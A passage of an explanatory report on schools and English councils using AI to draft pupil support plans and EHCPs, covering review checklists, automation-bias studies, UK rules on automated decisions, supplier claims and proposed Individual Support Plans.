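In the same survey, 15% of respondents said they had used AI to write a whole plan in 2024–25, up from 8% a year earlier. Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs* (2025) reports the organisation's warning that this could conflict with American law, which requires each IEP to be unique and individualised. A plan that could belong to any pupil is also of little use to Owen's teacher.

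AI could also make generic plans harder to spot. Coleman recognises copied plans because the wording repeats. A chatbot can reword the same standard advice for each pupil, so 32 plans might look individual while offering much the same help. A teacher who overuses a favourite target affects only her own pupils, but if hundreds of schools use one product, their plans will share its tendencies.

A school can test whether its own plans describe the child or just the diagnosis. A SENCO could take ten plans that staff wrote unaided and ten that began as AI drafts, remove the names and diagnoses, and ask colleagues who teach those children to match each plan to a child. If they match the AI-assisted plans as accurately as the others, the tool has probably not made the plans more generic. If they struggle with both sets, the school's plans were already too generic before it began using AI.

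## What must a person check before a draft becomes a plan?

Someone who knows the pupil has to trace each statement in the draft to a source, confirm that the school can provide the help, and look for anything the draft leaves out. The guidance calls for "significant professional review" of statutory documents but does not define it. Data protection law has a more exact test of human involvement, which concerns automated decisions. A support plan could become one if staff approve the software's choices without really considering them. Experiments with doctors suggest that even trained professionals often accept bad advice from software.

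### What the guidance offers a reviewer

The guidance's nearest thing to a checklist is FACTS, a five-step method for working with AI. The Department for Education introduces it in Module 4 as a way to structure prompts, but three of the steps are checks on the output. The *Module 2 transcript* describes it more fully, as steps for getting better results and making sure staff always check them. The right-hand column below applies each step to Owen's plan.

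| Step | What the guidance asks | On Owen's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Focus the prompt | Give context and state the task precisely | Enter the help the adults have agreed |
| Analyse the output | Use professional knowledge and trusted sources to test its accuracy | Find each need and each item of help in his file |
| Check for bias | Look for stereotypes and cultural assumptions | Ask whether anything comes from a label rather than from him |
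| Tailor it | Transform the draft to suit the pupils and the setting | Compare it with the timetable and the staff available |
| Strengthen the prompt | Work out what the prompt lacked | Note what the tool got wrong, for next term |

FACTS was evidently written with lessons in mind. Its suggested trusted sources are curriculum documents, exam board specifications and professional guidance, which cannot confirm that Owen loses the second half of an instruction. The reviewer needs to check that against his file and with the people who teach him.

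None of the five steps includes looking for what is missing from the draft. Elsewhere, the presenter warns that AI "may omit important context" and tells the teaching assistant who summarises her reading notes to add anything the tool missed. Victoria Hedlund, the bias researcher, suggests asking the tool after any output what assumptions it has made. This is quick and may expose a guess about Owen, but the tool's list could be incomplete too.

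The guidance also says that decisions must stay with "suitably qualified staff", but it doesn't specify which qualification suits which decision. Owen's teacher knows how he behaves in lessons, the SENCO knows what the language group can take on, and only the speech and language therapist can judge a statement about why he loses instructions. At least two people should probably review the draft. They should agree who is checking what, or each may assume that the other has compared the draft with the therapist's report.

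### Why is a fluent draft hard to check?

A teacher who starts with a finished draft tends to check it for mistakes, whereas a blank page would make her ask what Owen needs. The difficulties in the draft are already selected and ordered, so she may never think about the ones left out.

In Module 3, the Department for Education warns that many chatbots have persuasive or overly agreeable tones, and that people who treat AI as if it understood things may trust it too much and become complacent about checking.

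Omissions are harder to find than errors. Suppose Owen's file contains 40 relevant facts and the draft uses 12 of them. The SENCO can check those 12 by looking each one up in the file. To find out whether the draft should have included any of the other 28, she has to read the whole file, which the tool was supposed to save her from doing.

A draft can also make a decision seem final before anyone has made it. If Owen's parents arrive at a meeting to find a neatly typed plan, they may assume the school has made up its mind. His teacher may assume the same about a plan the SENCO has already tidied up. Everyone is still free to replace the language group with something else, but they would have to reopen a document that looks finished.

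### Do trained professionals catch bad advice?

People often fail to catch an AI system's mistakes, at least in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with suggestions from what was supposedly an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 82% to about 46%.

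A SENCO who has had a few good drafts from the tool is in a similar position to those radiologists after the first ten scans. She has some reason to trust it, and the next draft will look just like the others.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial closer to reviewing a written plan. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others, so the training did not fully protect them from bad advice. The trial did not test whether doctors do better without AI, because both groups had ChatGPT's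 advice.

Neither experiment involved teachers, and the comparison with support plans is imperfect. Owen's teacher has known him for months, so she has a better chance of noticing that a sentence is wrong than a radiologist, who may know a patient only from a scan. But while each scan had a correct grade, nobody has a correct version of Owen's plan to compare with the draft. The school may not discover a mistake until the review at Easter.

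Her knowledge of Owen helps only if she uses it. The ICO made a similar point about automated advice in 2019. It wrote that reviewers must "weigh-up" and "interpret" a recommendation rather than routinely apply it, and it thought they needed information that the system had not used, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). A SENCO who compares the draft only with the teacher's prompt can confirm that the two match, but not that either is right about Owen.

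As a quick precaution, a teacher can write down the two or three things that matter most for the pupil before opening the draft. Olivia Raven, an assistant headteacher interviewed in Module 4, goes further, advising teachers to "draft it first" so that their own thinking goes into the work. Drafting first uses up some of the time saved, but a few lines of notes would be enough for most plans.

### A four-line draft with four faults

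Suppose the school's approved tool produces this draft for Owen. The teacher's prompt contained her notes from the meeting on 4 November but not the teaching assistant's timetable.

> **Needs:** Owen carries out the first part of a spoken instruction and loses the rest. He explains his ideas well when he has something to point to.
>
> **Help:** Owen will have one-step instructions with picture cards, a weighted lap pad at carpet time, and a language group for 30 minutes every morning.
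>
> **Target:** Owen will follow instructions more confidently by Easter.
>
> **Review:** His teacher, the SENCO and his parents will meet in the last week of term.

The draft reads well, and the line about needs is accurate. The faults are in the rest.

| Fault | The check that finds it | What the plan should say |
|---|---|---|
| The weighted lap pad is in no source | Analyse: look for each item of help in the notes and the therapist's report | Nothing, unless the adults decide to try one |
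| The language group would need 150 minutes a week | Tailor: compare the plan with the teaching assistant's timetable, which has 60 | Three sessions of 20 minutes |
| "More confidently" is too vague to measure | Ask whether two adults watching Owen would agree that he had met the target | He will go from one step to three without help, in four lessons out of five |
| Owen's own view is missing | Compare the draft with a list of what every plan should contain | He likes the group but does not want to miss art |

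A careful reader could be sure from the draft alone only that the target is vague. Confirming any of the other faults requires information that is not in the draft.

The lap pad may be the most tempting to leave in. It sounds like expert advice because schools do use weighted pads with some children who have sensory difficulties, but nobody has recorded any such difficulty in Owen. The bias check might also catch it, if the reviewer asks where the idea came from. The pad could be worth trying, but the adults should discuss it as a new suggestion, not find it in the plan as though they had already agreed it.

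The hours in the draft look reasonable, but they don't match the timetable. If nobody checks, Owen's parents will expect two and a half hours a week and he will get one. At Easter the school would then be judging a kind of help it never provided. A prompt as specific as the one for Beth would probably have prevented the mismatch.

Owen's view is the easiest thing to miss, because every sentence in the draft could be correct without it. It also affects the rest of the plan. If the group meets during Thursday's art lesson, the teaching assistant can move the session, and Owen may be happier to go.

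### When does the law count a decision as automated?

In law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This definition comes from section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 of UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The articles apply when such a decision is also "significant", meaning it has a legal effect on someone or affects them to a similar degree.

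The old rules banned these decisions except in certain circumstances. The new ones generally permit them if the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, ask a human to intervene, and contest the result. To automate decisions that use special category data, such as health information, an organisation still needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that provides for the decision.

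According to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026), these rules took effect on 5 February 2026. The regulator's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement* confirms that all the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

The detailed advice is less settled. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is a draft from 31 March, and the consultation on it closed at the end of May. (ADM stands for automated decision-making.) Under the draft, a person who is meaningfully involved should:

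- review the decision at a point where this can really affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision

This is much more precise than "significant professional review". It also calls for an understanding of the software, which the guidance's phrase "suitably qualified staff" does not obviously include. A SENCO may know a lot about language difficulties without knowing that a chatbot can present a guess as a fact.

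Under the draft advice, spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have had no human involvement. A SENCO who reads ten of her school's 32 support plans has not been involved in the other 22. Entering the data does not count as human involvement if the system then makes the decision, so it is not enough for a teacher to have written the prompt. The person must also be involved before the decision takes effect, so if Owen's new help starts on Monday, the SENCO cannot wait until that Friday to read his plan.

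In government research quoted in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, so they are weak evidence of how many mistakes the checks caught.

Regulations now require the regulator to prepare a firmer standard, a code of practice on AI and automated decisions that must cover good practice with children's data, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. Courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases, as Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) explains. Ministers can also make regulations that define what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

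The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (*Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a mid-November report on online advertising, the regulator still described the code as forthcoming. For now, schools have binding rules on automated decisions but only draft advice on how to apply them.

### Does drafting a support plan fall under these rules?

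Drafting a support plan with AI does not normally fall under the rules on automated decisions. If the adults have agreed on the language group and the tool only writes this up, people have made the decision.

The position changes if the teacher asks the tool what help Owen should have. The ICO's definition of "decision" includes a conclusion that is reached by analysing someone's personal information and may influence what happens next. A recommended programme of help would probably qualify. It is less clear whether the decision would be significant. A support plan gives Owen no right he can enforce, so a legal effect is doubtful. But the draft advice lists access to education among the areas to consider, with "personalised learning" as an example. It also says that a decision with little impact on most people may be significant for a child. A plan that settles Owen's extra help until Easter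 could well be significant for him.

Whether the decision was automated would then depend on whether anyone was meaningfully involved. If the teacher and the SENCO discuss the suggestions with the pupil's parents, reject one and change another, they have made the decision themselves. If the SENCO approves 32 plans in an afternoon without opening the files, the school may have taken 32 automated decisions. Most of those plans probably contain health information, so the stricter rules would apply. The school would need explicit consent or a law that provides for the decision, and it is hard to see which law would allow a chatbot to decide what support a child gets.

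Offering Owen's parents a review afterwards would not solve the problem. The regulator, the ICO, distinguishes human involvement, which happens while a decision is being made, from human intervention, which is a safeguard after an automated decision (*What are the ADM safeguards?*). Parents are entitled to human intervention because the decision was made without human involvement.

A plan can pass the legal test without being good. If a SENCO read the four-line draft closely, deleted the lap pad and corrected the hours, that would clearly be meaningful involvement, but the plan would still not mention that Owen wants to stay in art.

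### What does a conversation add?

Some of the best ideas for a plan come up only when people talk about the child. That is why Peter Reeves, the school digital lead quoted earlier, worries about losing the conversations at annual reviews. He says in Module 4 that if the technology takes over too much, the process is no longer personalised.

At Owen's review, for example, the teaching assistant might mention that he copes well with instructions in PE, and his mother might add that he manages at home too if his sister goes first. The SENCO might then realise that he may be copying other children, and they could decide to seat him beside a reliable partner and see whether he can later manage without one. No document contained this idea. A chatbot might have suggested a partner as a general strategy, but it could not have drawn on what the teaching assistant and his mother said at the review.

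Reeves wants AI to free up time for more of these conversations, and the presenter hopes the time saved will go towards building relationships with learners and working directly with families. That is a good answer to his worry as long as the school does spend the time that way. It also helps to hold the meeting before anyone asks for a draft, because people may otherwise spend it correcting the draft's sentences. Some parents, though, find it easier to respond to something on paper.

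### Will new teachers learn to judge a plan?

The guidance warns of "cognitive outsourcing", relying on AI so heavily that people begin to lose their skills and judgement. The presenter is particularly concerned about teachers early in their careers. Planning a lesson makes them think about the order of ideas and the mistakes pupils are likely to make, and if AI does that thinking, they may never learn to do it well.

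The presenter's concern about lesson planning also applies to support plans. A new teacher who writes Owen's plan has to separate what she has seen from what she assumes, then decide what he could realistically do by Easter. She needs both skills to review an AI draft. If she has only ever reviewed drafts, she may not have learned them, and teacher review will become a weaker safeguard as experienced colleagues retire.

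The warning is plausible, but the presenter does not cite any study of teachers who lost skills this way, or say how much practice teachers need. Writing plans badly, alone and late at night is not especially good training either. A school could ask new teachers to write their first few plans themselves and go through them with the SENCO. After that, the teachers could use the tool for the wording but still decide on the needs and the target before they open it.

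### Who answers for a faulty plan?

The school is accountable to Owen's family for a faulty plan, whether a teacher or a chatbot wrote the first draft. The Department for Education says that staff remain responsible for checking accuracy, understanding the implications and making the final decisions. In its example of an AI-assisted safeguarding briefing, the person who shares the briefing is responsible for its accuracy. By the same reasoning, the teacher who gives Owen's parents the plan should be able to explain every line of it.

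If the headteacher gave her five minutes to check each plan and no training in the tool, the school's leaders are at least partly at fault. The regulator's advertising report applies the same principle to organisations, which remain responsible for personal data even when an AI system does the work. If the software mixed up two pupils' records, for example, the company might owe the school something under their contract, but the school would still have to correct Owen's plan.

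A short record makes it easier to see what happened. The ICO's draft advice tells organisations to record how a person was involved in a decision, and for a support plan two or three lines would do:

> I checked the draft against the notes of 4 November and the therapist's report. I removed the lap pad because it had no source, and changed the group to three 20-minute sessions to fit the timetable. I also rewrote the target and added Owen's view about art.

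If his parents discover in June that the plan still lists a lap pad, the school should correct it and tell everyone who works from it. The SENCO should then check later documents for the same sentence, because the school may have copied this plan to start the next term's and may also have sent it to the local authority with a request for an EHC needs assessment.

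## Why do councils use AI to draft EHCPs?

Councils use AI to draft EHCPs because requests have almost doubled since 2019, and fewer than half of new plans now meet the 20-week legal limit. A caseworker uploads the professionals' reports, the software produces a draft, and the caseworker checks it. This probably saves some time on each plan, but most of the evidence comes from suppliers. Much of the delay is also due to a shortage of educational psychologists. The main risk for families is that the software may summarise specific help in terms too vague to enforce.

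### How far behind are councils?

Councils in England received 162,700 requests for an EHC needs assessment in 2025, up from 82,300 in 2019, according to Explore education statistics. The number of new plans more than doubled over the same period, to 110,700. Councils issued 60.4% of new plans within 20 weeks in 2019. That share fell to 46.1% in 2025, the lowest on record, Schools Week reports. Both percentages exclude cases where the law allows extra time.

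New plans took 24 weeks on average, but about one in ten took more than a year in 2025, double the share in 2023.

Councils also have to revise existing plans. They completed 339,000 of the annual reviews due in 2025 and decided to amend the plan in 200,000 of them. They had nearly twice as many plans to revise as new ones to write, although an amendment may change only a few lines.

Drafting also comes late in the process. If an assessment runs until week 16, the council has four weeks left to issue the final plan, and must give parents at least 15 days of that time to comment on the draft. That leaves an officer who is on schedule about two weeks to turn the assessment reports into a draft.

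### What does Somerset's tool do?

Somerset Council announced a trial of its EHC Plan Digital Assistant in May 2025. According to the council's factsheet for families, *Improving Education, Health and Care Plan processes*, the tool uses only documents that professionals and families provide during the assessment. For Owen, these would include the psychologist's advice, the therapist's report, the school's contribution and his parents' views. The tool arranges the details into a first draft, which a SEND officer reviews, edits and approves before his parents see it.

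The council tells families that the tool makes no decisions about support and that a human will always be involved. It says it keeps the data in a "controlled, licensed environment", does not share it with outside companies and does not use it to train AI models. But it has used data from current and new EHCPs to test the tool.

The council is much vaguer about the results of those tests. On a web page dated 21 May 2026, *Education, Health and Care Plan Digital Assistant AI Tool*, Somerset Council says the tool has undergone "extensive testing" of its effectiveness and safety, but not how many drafts it tested, how many mistakes officers found or how long the corrections took. The factsheet promises plans of "a reliable quality, every time", but the council gives no figures to support this, and plans with a consistent layout can still be inaccurate.

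It is also unclear whether the tool is in use. The web page describes it as a working part of the service, but the factsheet, which the council updated six weeks later, still includes the sentence "It is not live." Somerset Council had published the same wording in October 2025, so the sentence may be out of date. Parents who read both pages could not tell whether AI might have drafted their child's plan, but a note on the draft itself would make this clear.

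The officer who reviews the draft may also not know the child. To cope with demand, Somerset now assigns a SEND officer only after the assessment is complete and the council has decided whether to issue a plan (Somerset Council, *Education, Health and Care plan waiting times*). Owen's officer would at first know him only from the reports the tool had used. The officer could check the draft against those reports, but would need to talk to Owen's parents or teacher to find out if a report was wrong.

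### Would faster drafting shorten the wait?

Faster drafting would help Somerset, but probably not much. Plans the council finished between February and April 2026 took 51 weeks on average. In those three months it received 369 requests and finalised 123 plans. Nationally, about 61% of requests lead to a plan, so these would eventually lead to around 225. The council was therefore finishing little more than half the number needed to keep up with new requests.

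If the tool saved five hours on every plan, it would save 615 hours over 123 plans, or roughly the time of one and a half full-time officers. This would help, especially as Somerset has warned lower-priority families that drafting and finalising their plans may take longer than usual. But the council also attributes delays to pressure on its educational psychologists, and a drafting tool cannot be used until they have written their advice.

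Somerset councillors have turned to money and staff instead. On 20 May 2026 they passed a cross-party motion to complete at least 40% of assessments within 20 weeks, a limit that no more than 5% were meeting at the time (Mumby, 2026, *Somerset Council unites to demand urgent action on SEND assessment delays*). The council has since agreed to spend £3.169 million on clearing most of the backlog. The wider investment will pay for more psychologists, SEND officers and legal staff.

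AI is unlikely to explain much of Stoke-on-Trent's improvement in issuing EHCPs on time. The council issued 43% within 20 weeks in 2023–24, and a provisional 83% in April 2025, according to BBC News' *AI speeding up special educational needs reports*. However, it had also recruited more educational psychologists, changed how it processed applications and offered help earlier to reduce demand. In September 2025, the council still called its AI work "an early-stage pilot" in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance SEND Services in Stoke-on-Trent* (2025). That page has no evaluation figures that separate the effect of AI from that of the other changes.

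Stoke was clearer than Somerset about the review. Delyth Mathieson, an assistant director at the council, told councillors that a caseworker who knows the children checks each report for anything the AI has misunderstood. This is a serious check, but the caseworker still does all the reading, so the tool mainly saves what Mathieson called the "cut-and-paste exercise".

Stoke also still needed psychologists. Corrigan (2025) reports in *Council to spend £1.6m on educational psychologists* that the council's leaders approved up to £1.6 million for outside assessors in November 2025.

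### Can suppliers' time savings be trusted?

Suppliers advertise large savings, but their figures are hard to trace and sometimes inconsistent. In a brochure for its drafting tool, Agilisys (2025) claims an average saving of 80% per plan and a total saving of more than 1,000 hours for more than 500 children, or about two hours each. But the barristers de Coverley and Hirschmann (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Education and EHC Plans* that the company has elsewhere advertised a saving of over six hours on each EHCP. At that rate, the total for 500 children would be more than 3,000 hours.

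The brochure also quotes a SEND lead at a pilot council who used to need about a day to write an EHCP and can now write "two or even three a day". That saves between a half and two thirds of the time, which is less than 80% but would still be impressive. However, it is one person's estimate.

Other suppliers' claims do little to confirm the figure. Outcomes Matter Consulting's *Service Definition Document for EHCP Plus* (2025) promises to cut drafting from six hours to under one, but the firm developed that product with Agilisys, so the two claims are not independent. Invision360's *How AI is transforming SEND documentation* says "studies show" that SEND professionals spend six to eight hours on a draft, but names no study. It adds that AI can do the first 70–80% of the drafting. Even if that is true, the rest may take most of the time, because it includes the parts that need thought.

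Public bodies were interested in using AI to help produce EHCPs well before ChatGPT. In December 2018 Ealing, Staffordshire and Suffolk received £99,000 from a government fund to explore the idea, according to Local Digital's *Using Analytics and AI to aid the production of EHCPs*. Their final report, which de Coverley and Hirschmann quote, estimated savings of around 25%, or more than £60 million a year nationally. This estimate does not disprove the larger claims, because it was a forecast from a five-month project and may cover more of the process than drafting.

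A better test would start with how long the work takes now. The Department for Education surveyed councils on this for *Time spent on process for new education, health and care plans* (2026), which covers psychologists, social workers and managers as well as case officers. A council could then time its own drafts with and without the tool, including the time spent checking them.

A sales demonstration is a poor way to judge these products. Imosphere, another supplier, warns in *Choosing AI for EHCP work?* that general AI models and specialist products will both produce a fluent, professional-looking draft in a short demonstration. Imosphere wants councils to choose its own product, but the warning is sensible.

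It is uncertain how many councils use AI for EHCPs. Agilisys (2026) counts 6,939 uses of its tool by 25 local authorities, about one in six, between September 2025 and July 2026. Even if every use had produced a different new plan, that would be only around 6% of a year's total. Other councils use rival products or are just starting. In January 2026, for example, one council's director for children and families approved buying an EHCP report-writing tool, according to Open Council Network's *Deployment of Conversation to Assessment and Education Health and Care Plan Report* (2026).

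### How can a summary weaken a child's rights?

An EHCP is enforceable only as far as its wording allows. Under the SEND Code of Practice, the provision in section F must be "detailed and specific" and should normally be quantified, for example by the type, hours and frequency of support and the expertise of the person giving it. A council has some room to leave out numbers where support has to vary with the child's needs, but it should be able to explain why.

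Suppose the therapist who assessed Owen recommends "weekly 45-minute sessions with a speech therapist", and the tool condenses this to "regular speech and language input" in the draft EHCP. The new wording sounds professional and isn't false, but it no longer specifies how often the sessions happen, how long they last or who provides them, which is almost everything his parents could hold the council to.

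| What the therapist wrote | What the draft has | What Owen might then get |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Regular | One session each half-term |
| 45 minutes | No length | Ten minutes |
| With a speech therapist | Speech and language input | A worksheet with a teaching assistant |

The therapist's version comes to 28.5 hours over a 38-week school year. Six ten-minute sessions come to one hour, and the council could still argue that they were regular.

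Precise wording lets parents point to what is missing. In *Stoke-on-Trent City Council (24 004 296)*, a mother complained to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about councils. She said her child had not received the help in an EHCP, which included speech and language therapy and occupational therapy. The ombudsman upheld her complaint. The council was to apologise, explain how the child would catch up on the missed help, and pay her £200. She would have found it much harder to show that anything was missing if the plan had promised only "regular input".

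The drafting tool can change how much support a council owes a pupil, so it is too simple to call it administrative. Nobody at the council decided to give Owen less therapy, but the change from "weekly" to "regular" reduced what the council owed him. The same thing can happen when reports disagree. If the therapist recommends weekly sessions and the school suggests fortnightly ones, a draft that combines them into one sentence must either choose one or hide the disagreement. The officer needs to see both recommendations before deciding.

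People can write vague plans without software, and a council that is short of therapists has a reason to prefer wording such as "regular input". AI could help to prevent this. A tool could mark every item in section F that has no number, and Invision360 says its product flags needs in section B that do not match the provision in section F. De Coverley and Hirschmann note that AI can already link each item of provision to the document it came from, so an officer could quickly find the therapist's original sentence.

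The officer can't use those links to find a recommendation that the tool has left out, and so also has to check the draft for each recommendation in the reports. Owen's parents can do the same, because they receive the reports with the draft plan.

### What do lawyers and parents think?

De Coverley and Hirschmann consider it "inevitable" that families will go to court where councils use AI to generate EHCPs without adequate human oversight. They identify two likely grounds. An officer might "fetter their discretion" by treating the draft as settled instead of making their own decision. Or the officer might ignore important evidence, for instance by approving Owen's plan without opening the therapist's report.

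These arguments are about how the council reached its decision, so they belong in judicial review. An appeal to the SEND tribunal is about what the plan contains. Owen's parents could argue there that "regular input" is too vague, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. An appeal would be more useful for most families because the tribunal can order the council to change the plan.

The barristers compare the risk with what they call the "great algorithm fiasco" of 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. De Coverley was involved in the legal challenge. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Ofqual's algorithm produced the actual grades, while an officer can rewrite a draft plan. The comparison is much stronger if officers approve drafts without reading the evidence.

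Both barristers would prefer more funding, but since money is short they welcome "carefully introduced" AI tools that free up people's time. They doubt that AI can make all the fine-tuned decisions an EHCP needs. They also expect pressure to standardise plans and expert reports, partly so that AI mistakes are easier to find. Several experts already worry that shortening their reports to suit tribunals conflicts with their duties to children with complex needs.

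No ombudsman or tribunal decision about an AI-drafted EHCP is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that the drafts are good, because the tribunal does not routinely publish its SEND decisions and parents may not know that the council used AI.

A complaint about Somerset Council shows how such a dispute might be divided between the ombudsman and the tribunal. In *Somerset Council (25 003 763)* (2025), a mother complained to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman that her child's plan was poorly written and left out important information. The ombudsman upheld her complaint about delay but could not investigate the plan's contents because she had appealed to the tribunal. The ombudsman's summary does not mention AI, and there is no reason to assume the council had used it.

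Ruth Hobbs, chief executive of Somerset Parent Carer Forum, told BBC News for *Council trialling AI for special needs reports* that she saw benefits but was concerned about vulnerable children's data. If AI meant that caseworkers spent more time face to face with families, she said, that "has to be a good thing". Heather Shearer, the councillor responsible for children's services, responded to concerns like these by saying that people would still make the decisions. In Lepone (2025), *AI trial could reduce care waiting times for vulnerable children*, a council spokesperson also promised that the council would never write EHCPs "simply using AI alone".

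The council's replies cover who makes the decisions but not what the officer must check. IPSEA, a legal advice charity, does not appear to have published a position on AI-drafted EHCPs.

Some campaigners have also criticised the AI-generated Local SEND Reform Plans that councils are preparing for the government's reforms. These plans set out provision for a whole area, not for an individual child. Keer (2026), in *The AI-generated Local SEND Reform Plans that will dictate local SEND provision*, warns of "huge hidden risks" in them.

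### Do councils and schools work to different rules?

Councils and schools follow much the same principle, that AI may draft but a person must review. The guidance allows schools to use AI to help with their EHCP contributions if a professional reviews the result properly, and Somerset and Stoke promise that an officer will review every draft plan.

Councils have less specific advice than schools, even though they write the document that families can enforce. The guidance does not cover their officers, and there appears to be no national rule specific to AI-drafted EHCPs. In February 2025 Lord Vallance, a minister, answered a question about councils' use of AI by pointing to the government's AI Playbook for the whole public sector (Parallel Parliament, *Local Government*, 2025). That July another minister, Matthew Pennycook, said the government supported "responsible integration" of AI across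 local government (Parallel Parliament). De Coverley and Hirschmann thought guidance for councils might well follow and would need unusually frequent updates.

Councils must obey SEND and data protection law. If an officer approves a plan without any real involvement, data protection law's rules on automated decisions apply.

The risk may be greater when a school and a council both use AI for the same child. Suppose Owen's SENCO uses it to draft the school's contribution and overlooks a sentence the AI invented, which says that Owen becomes anxious when routines change. The council's tool copies this into section B. The officer checks the draft against the school's report, finds the same sentence there and approves the draft.

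Both reviews have taken place, and the EHCP now describes a need that nobody has seen in Owen. A professional report supports it, so the officer could not have found the mistake by checking the paperwork. Finding it takes someone who knows him, so the officer should ask Owen's parents and teacher whether there is anything in the draft they do not recognise.

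## What would change if support plans became a legal duty?

Schools and colleges would have to write an Individual Support Plan (ISP) for every pupil with SEND, probably from September 2029, and Ofsted would inspect the plans' quality. The guidance allows AI to draft support plans but requires significant professional review of statutory documents. An ISP would be both, and the guidance does not settle which rule would apply. At today's numbers, about 1.9 million pupils in England would need an ISP. AI could therefore save schools a great deal of time, but a fault in a popular tool could affect thousands of children.

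### What the government proposed

On 23 February 2026 the DfE published a white paper on schools, together with a consultation paper, *SEND reform: putting children and young people first* (2026). It proposed that every mainstream school should offer all pupils good teaching and early help, with three layers of extra support above that:

- **Targeted:** help that the school provides itself, such as Owen's language group
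- **Targeted Plus:** help that also involves outside experts, such as a speech and language therapist
- **Specialist:** a full package of help for pupils with the most complex needs

Pupils in all three layers would have an ISP. Schools, colleges, maintained nursery schools and nurseries based in schools would have a duty to write one. The DfE has not decided what to require of private and voluntary nurseries, and has promised to consult on that.

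EHCPs would continue, but only for pupils who need one of a set of nationally defined "Specialist Provision Packages". The DfE first envisaged about seven packages, but a senior official said in October that it would be "fine" to have more (Lucas, 2026, *More SEND packages than planned 'fine', says DfE boss*). The department expects the share of pupils with an EHCP to keep rising until 2029–30 and then return to around "today's level" by 2035. That level was 5.3% in the consultation paper, but the share has since reached 6.0%.

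A pupil with an EHCP would also have an ISP. The EHCP would guarantee the package, and the ISP would set out the day-to-day detail. Much of what councils now write into EHCPs would therefore move into ISPs, which schools write.

### What would an ISP contain, and who could see it?

An ISP would have to record the pupil's barriers to learning, the provision, any reasonable adjustments and the intended outcomes. Owen's one-page plan already covers most of this. For a pupil on Targeted support, the ISP should also use methods from the National Inclusion Standards, a digital library of evidence-based approaches that the DfE plans to provide by 2028. Staff would have to develop the plan with parents.

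Schools would also have to review each plan at least once a year. Under the current Code, parents should have three meetings a year, so the new duty would be firmer but could require fewer reviews. But the DfE calls the ISP a "living product" that staff should update as needs change, and the revised Code may well keep the termly meetings.

The plans would be digital and follow a standard format. Parents and the pupil's next school or college would see them. Inspectors would assess them, and the DfE expects governors to read a sample. The DfE has not set out whether council or NHS staff could open an ISP, or how long anyone would keep it. These gaps matter because most ISPs would probably include health information.

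Easier sharing should spare families from explaining everything again at each new school, but it would also spread mistakes. If the weighted lap pad from the faulty draft stayed in Owen's ISP, staff at his secondary school could read about it before meeting him.

### Does the consultation mention AI?

The DfE discusses AI in a short section on data and technology, but neither proposes nor rules out using it to draft ISPs. It hopes AI will cut teachers' workload and make systems more efficient, and warns against "crude uses" that stop children developing their own thinking. It also expects "digital processes" to relieve SENCOs of routine administration, but does not say whether these include AI drafting.

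The department says software that claims to identify or screen for particular needs must be robustly evaluated, but it does not set a similar test for software that writes plans.

It used AI to find themes in the consultation responses. AI would make no decisions, and staff would check the results, much as the guidance recommends for schools.

The DfE also wants a "digital, data-driven system" for SEND. Its research found that schools keep records in separate systems that cannot easily share information. But the consultation paper leaves open whether ISPs would be held on one national platform or whether many suppliers would follow a common format.

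The choice between a national platform and a common format would affect how schools use AI. On a national platform, the DfE could test one drafting tool thoroughly and spare small primaries much of the work of checking suppliers, but any fault the DfE missed would reach every school that used the tool. With a common format, each supplier could add its own AI. Faults would differ from product to product, and schools would have to find them themselves.

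### When would the duty begin?

| When | What the government plans |
|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Publish the Bill |
| By 2028 | Provide the National Inclusion Standards |
| September 2029 | Bring the new law into effect, including the duty to write ISPs |
| September 2030 | Move the first pupils with existing EHCPs to the new system |

The timetable for legislation is already slipping. The government had expected to publish a draft this autumn. Since the consultation closed in mid-May, Andy Burnham has become Prime Minister, and Lucy Powell is now Education Secretary, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Upcoming SEND reforms*.

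Powell told MPs at a hearing on 4 November that she was now looking at a date "very early on in the new year" (Booth, 2026, *Lucy Powell's first education committee*). She said the worst outcome would be a law that "isn't quite right" and that people do not trust. Greensheets' *SEND reforms face potential delay* (2026) says the delay could push back the September 2029 start.

By early December the government did not appear to have published its response to the consultation. It has promised a separate consultation on the new Code after that response, so schools may wait some time for detailed rules on ISPs. Powell does not seem to have dropped the proposed legal duty. Parliament could still change it, and *SEND debate (again)* (Tirraoro, 2026) reports that MPs have been pressing ministers to keep disabled children's existing rights.

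Owen would be among the first pupils affected. If he is in Year 3 now, he will start Year 6 in September 2029. If he has an EHCP by then, the council would reassess him during that year. If he did not need a specialist package, his EHCP would end when he left primary school, and he would start secondary school with only an ISP.

### Could AI still write the first draft?

The guidance treats support plans and statutory documents separately, which works now because the law does not require support plans. An ISP would be both a support plan and a statutory document. The current text could be applied to it in at least three ways.

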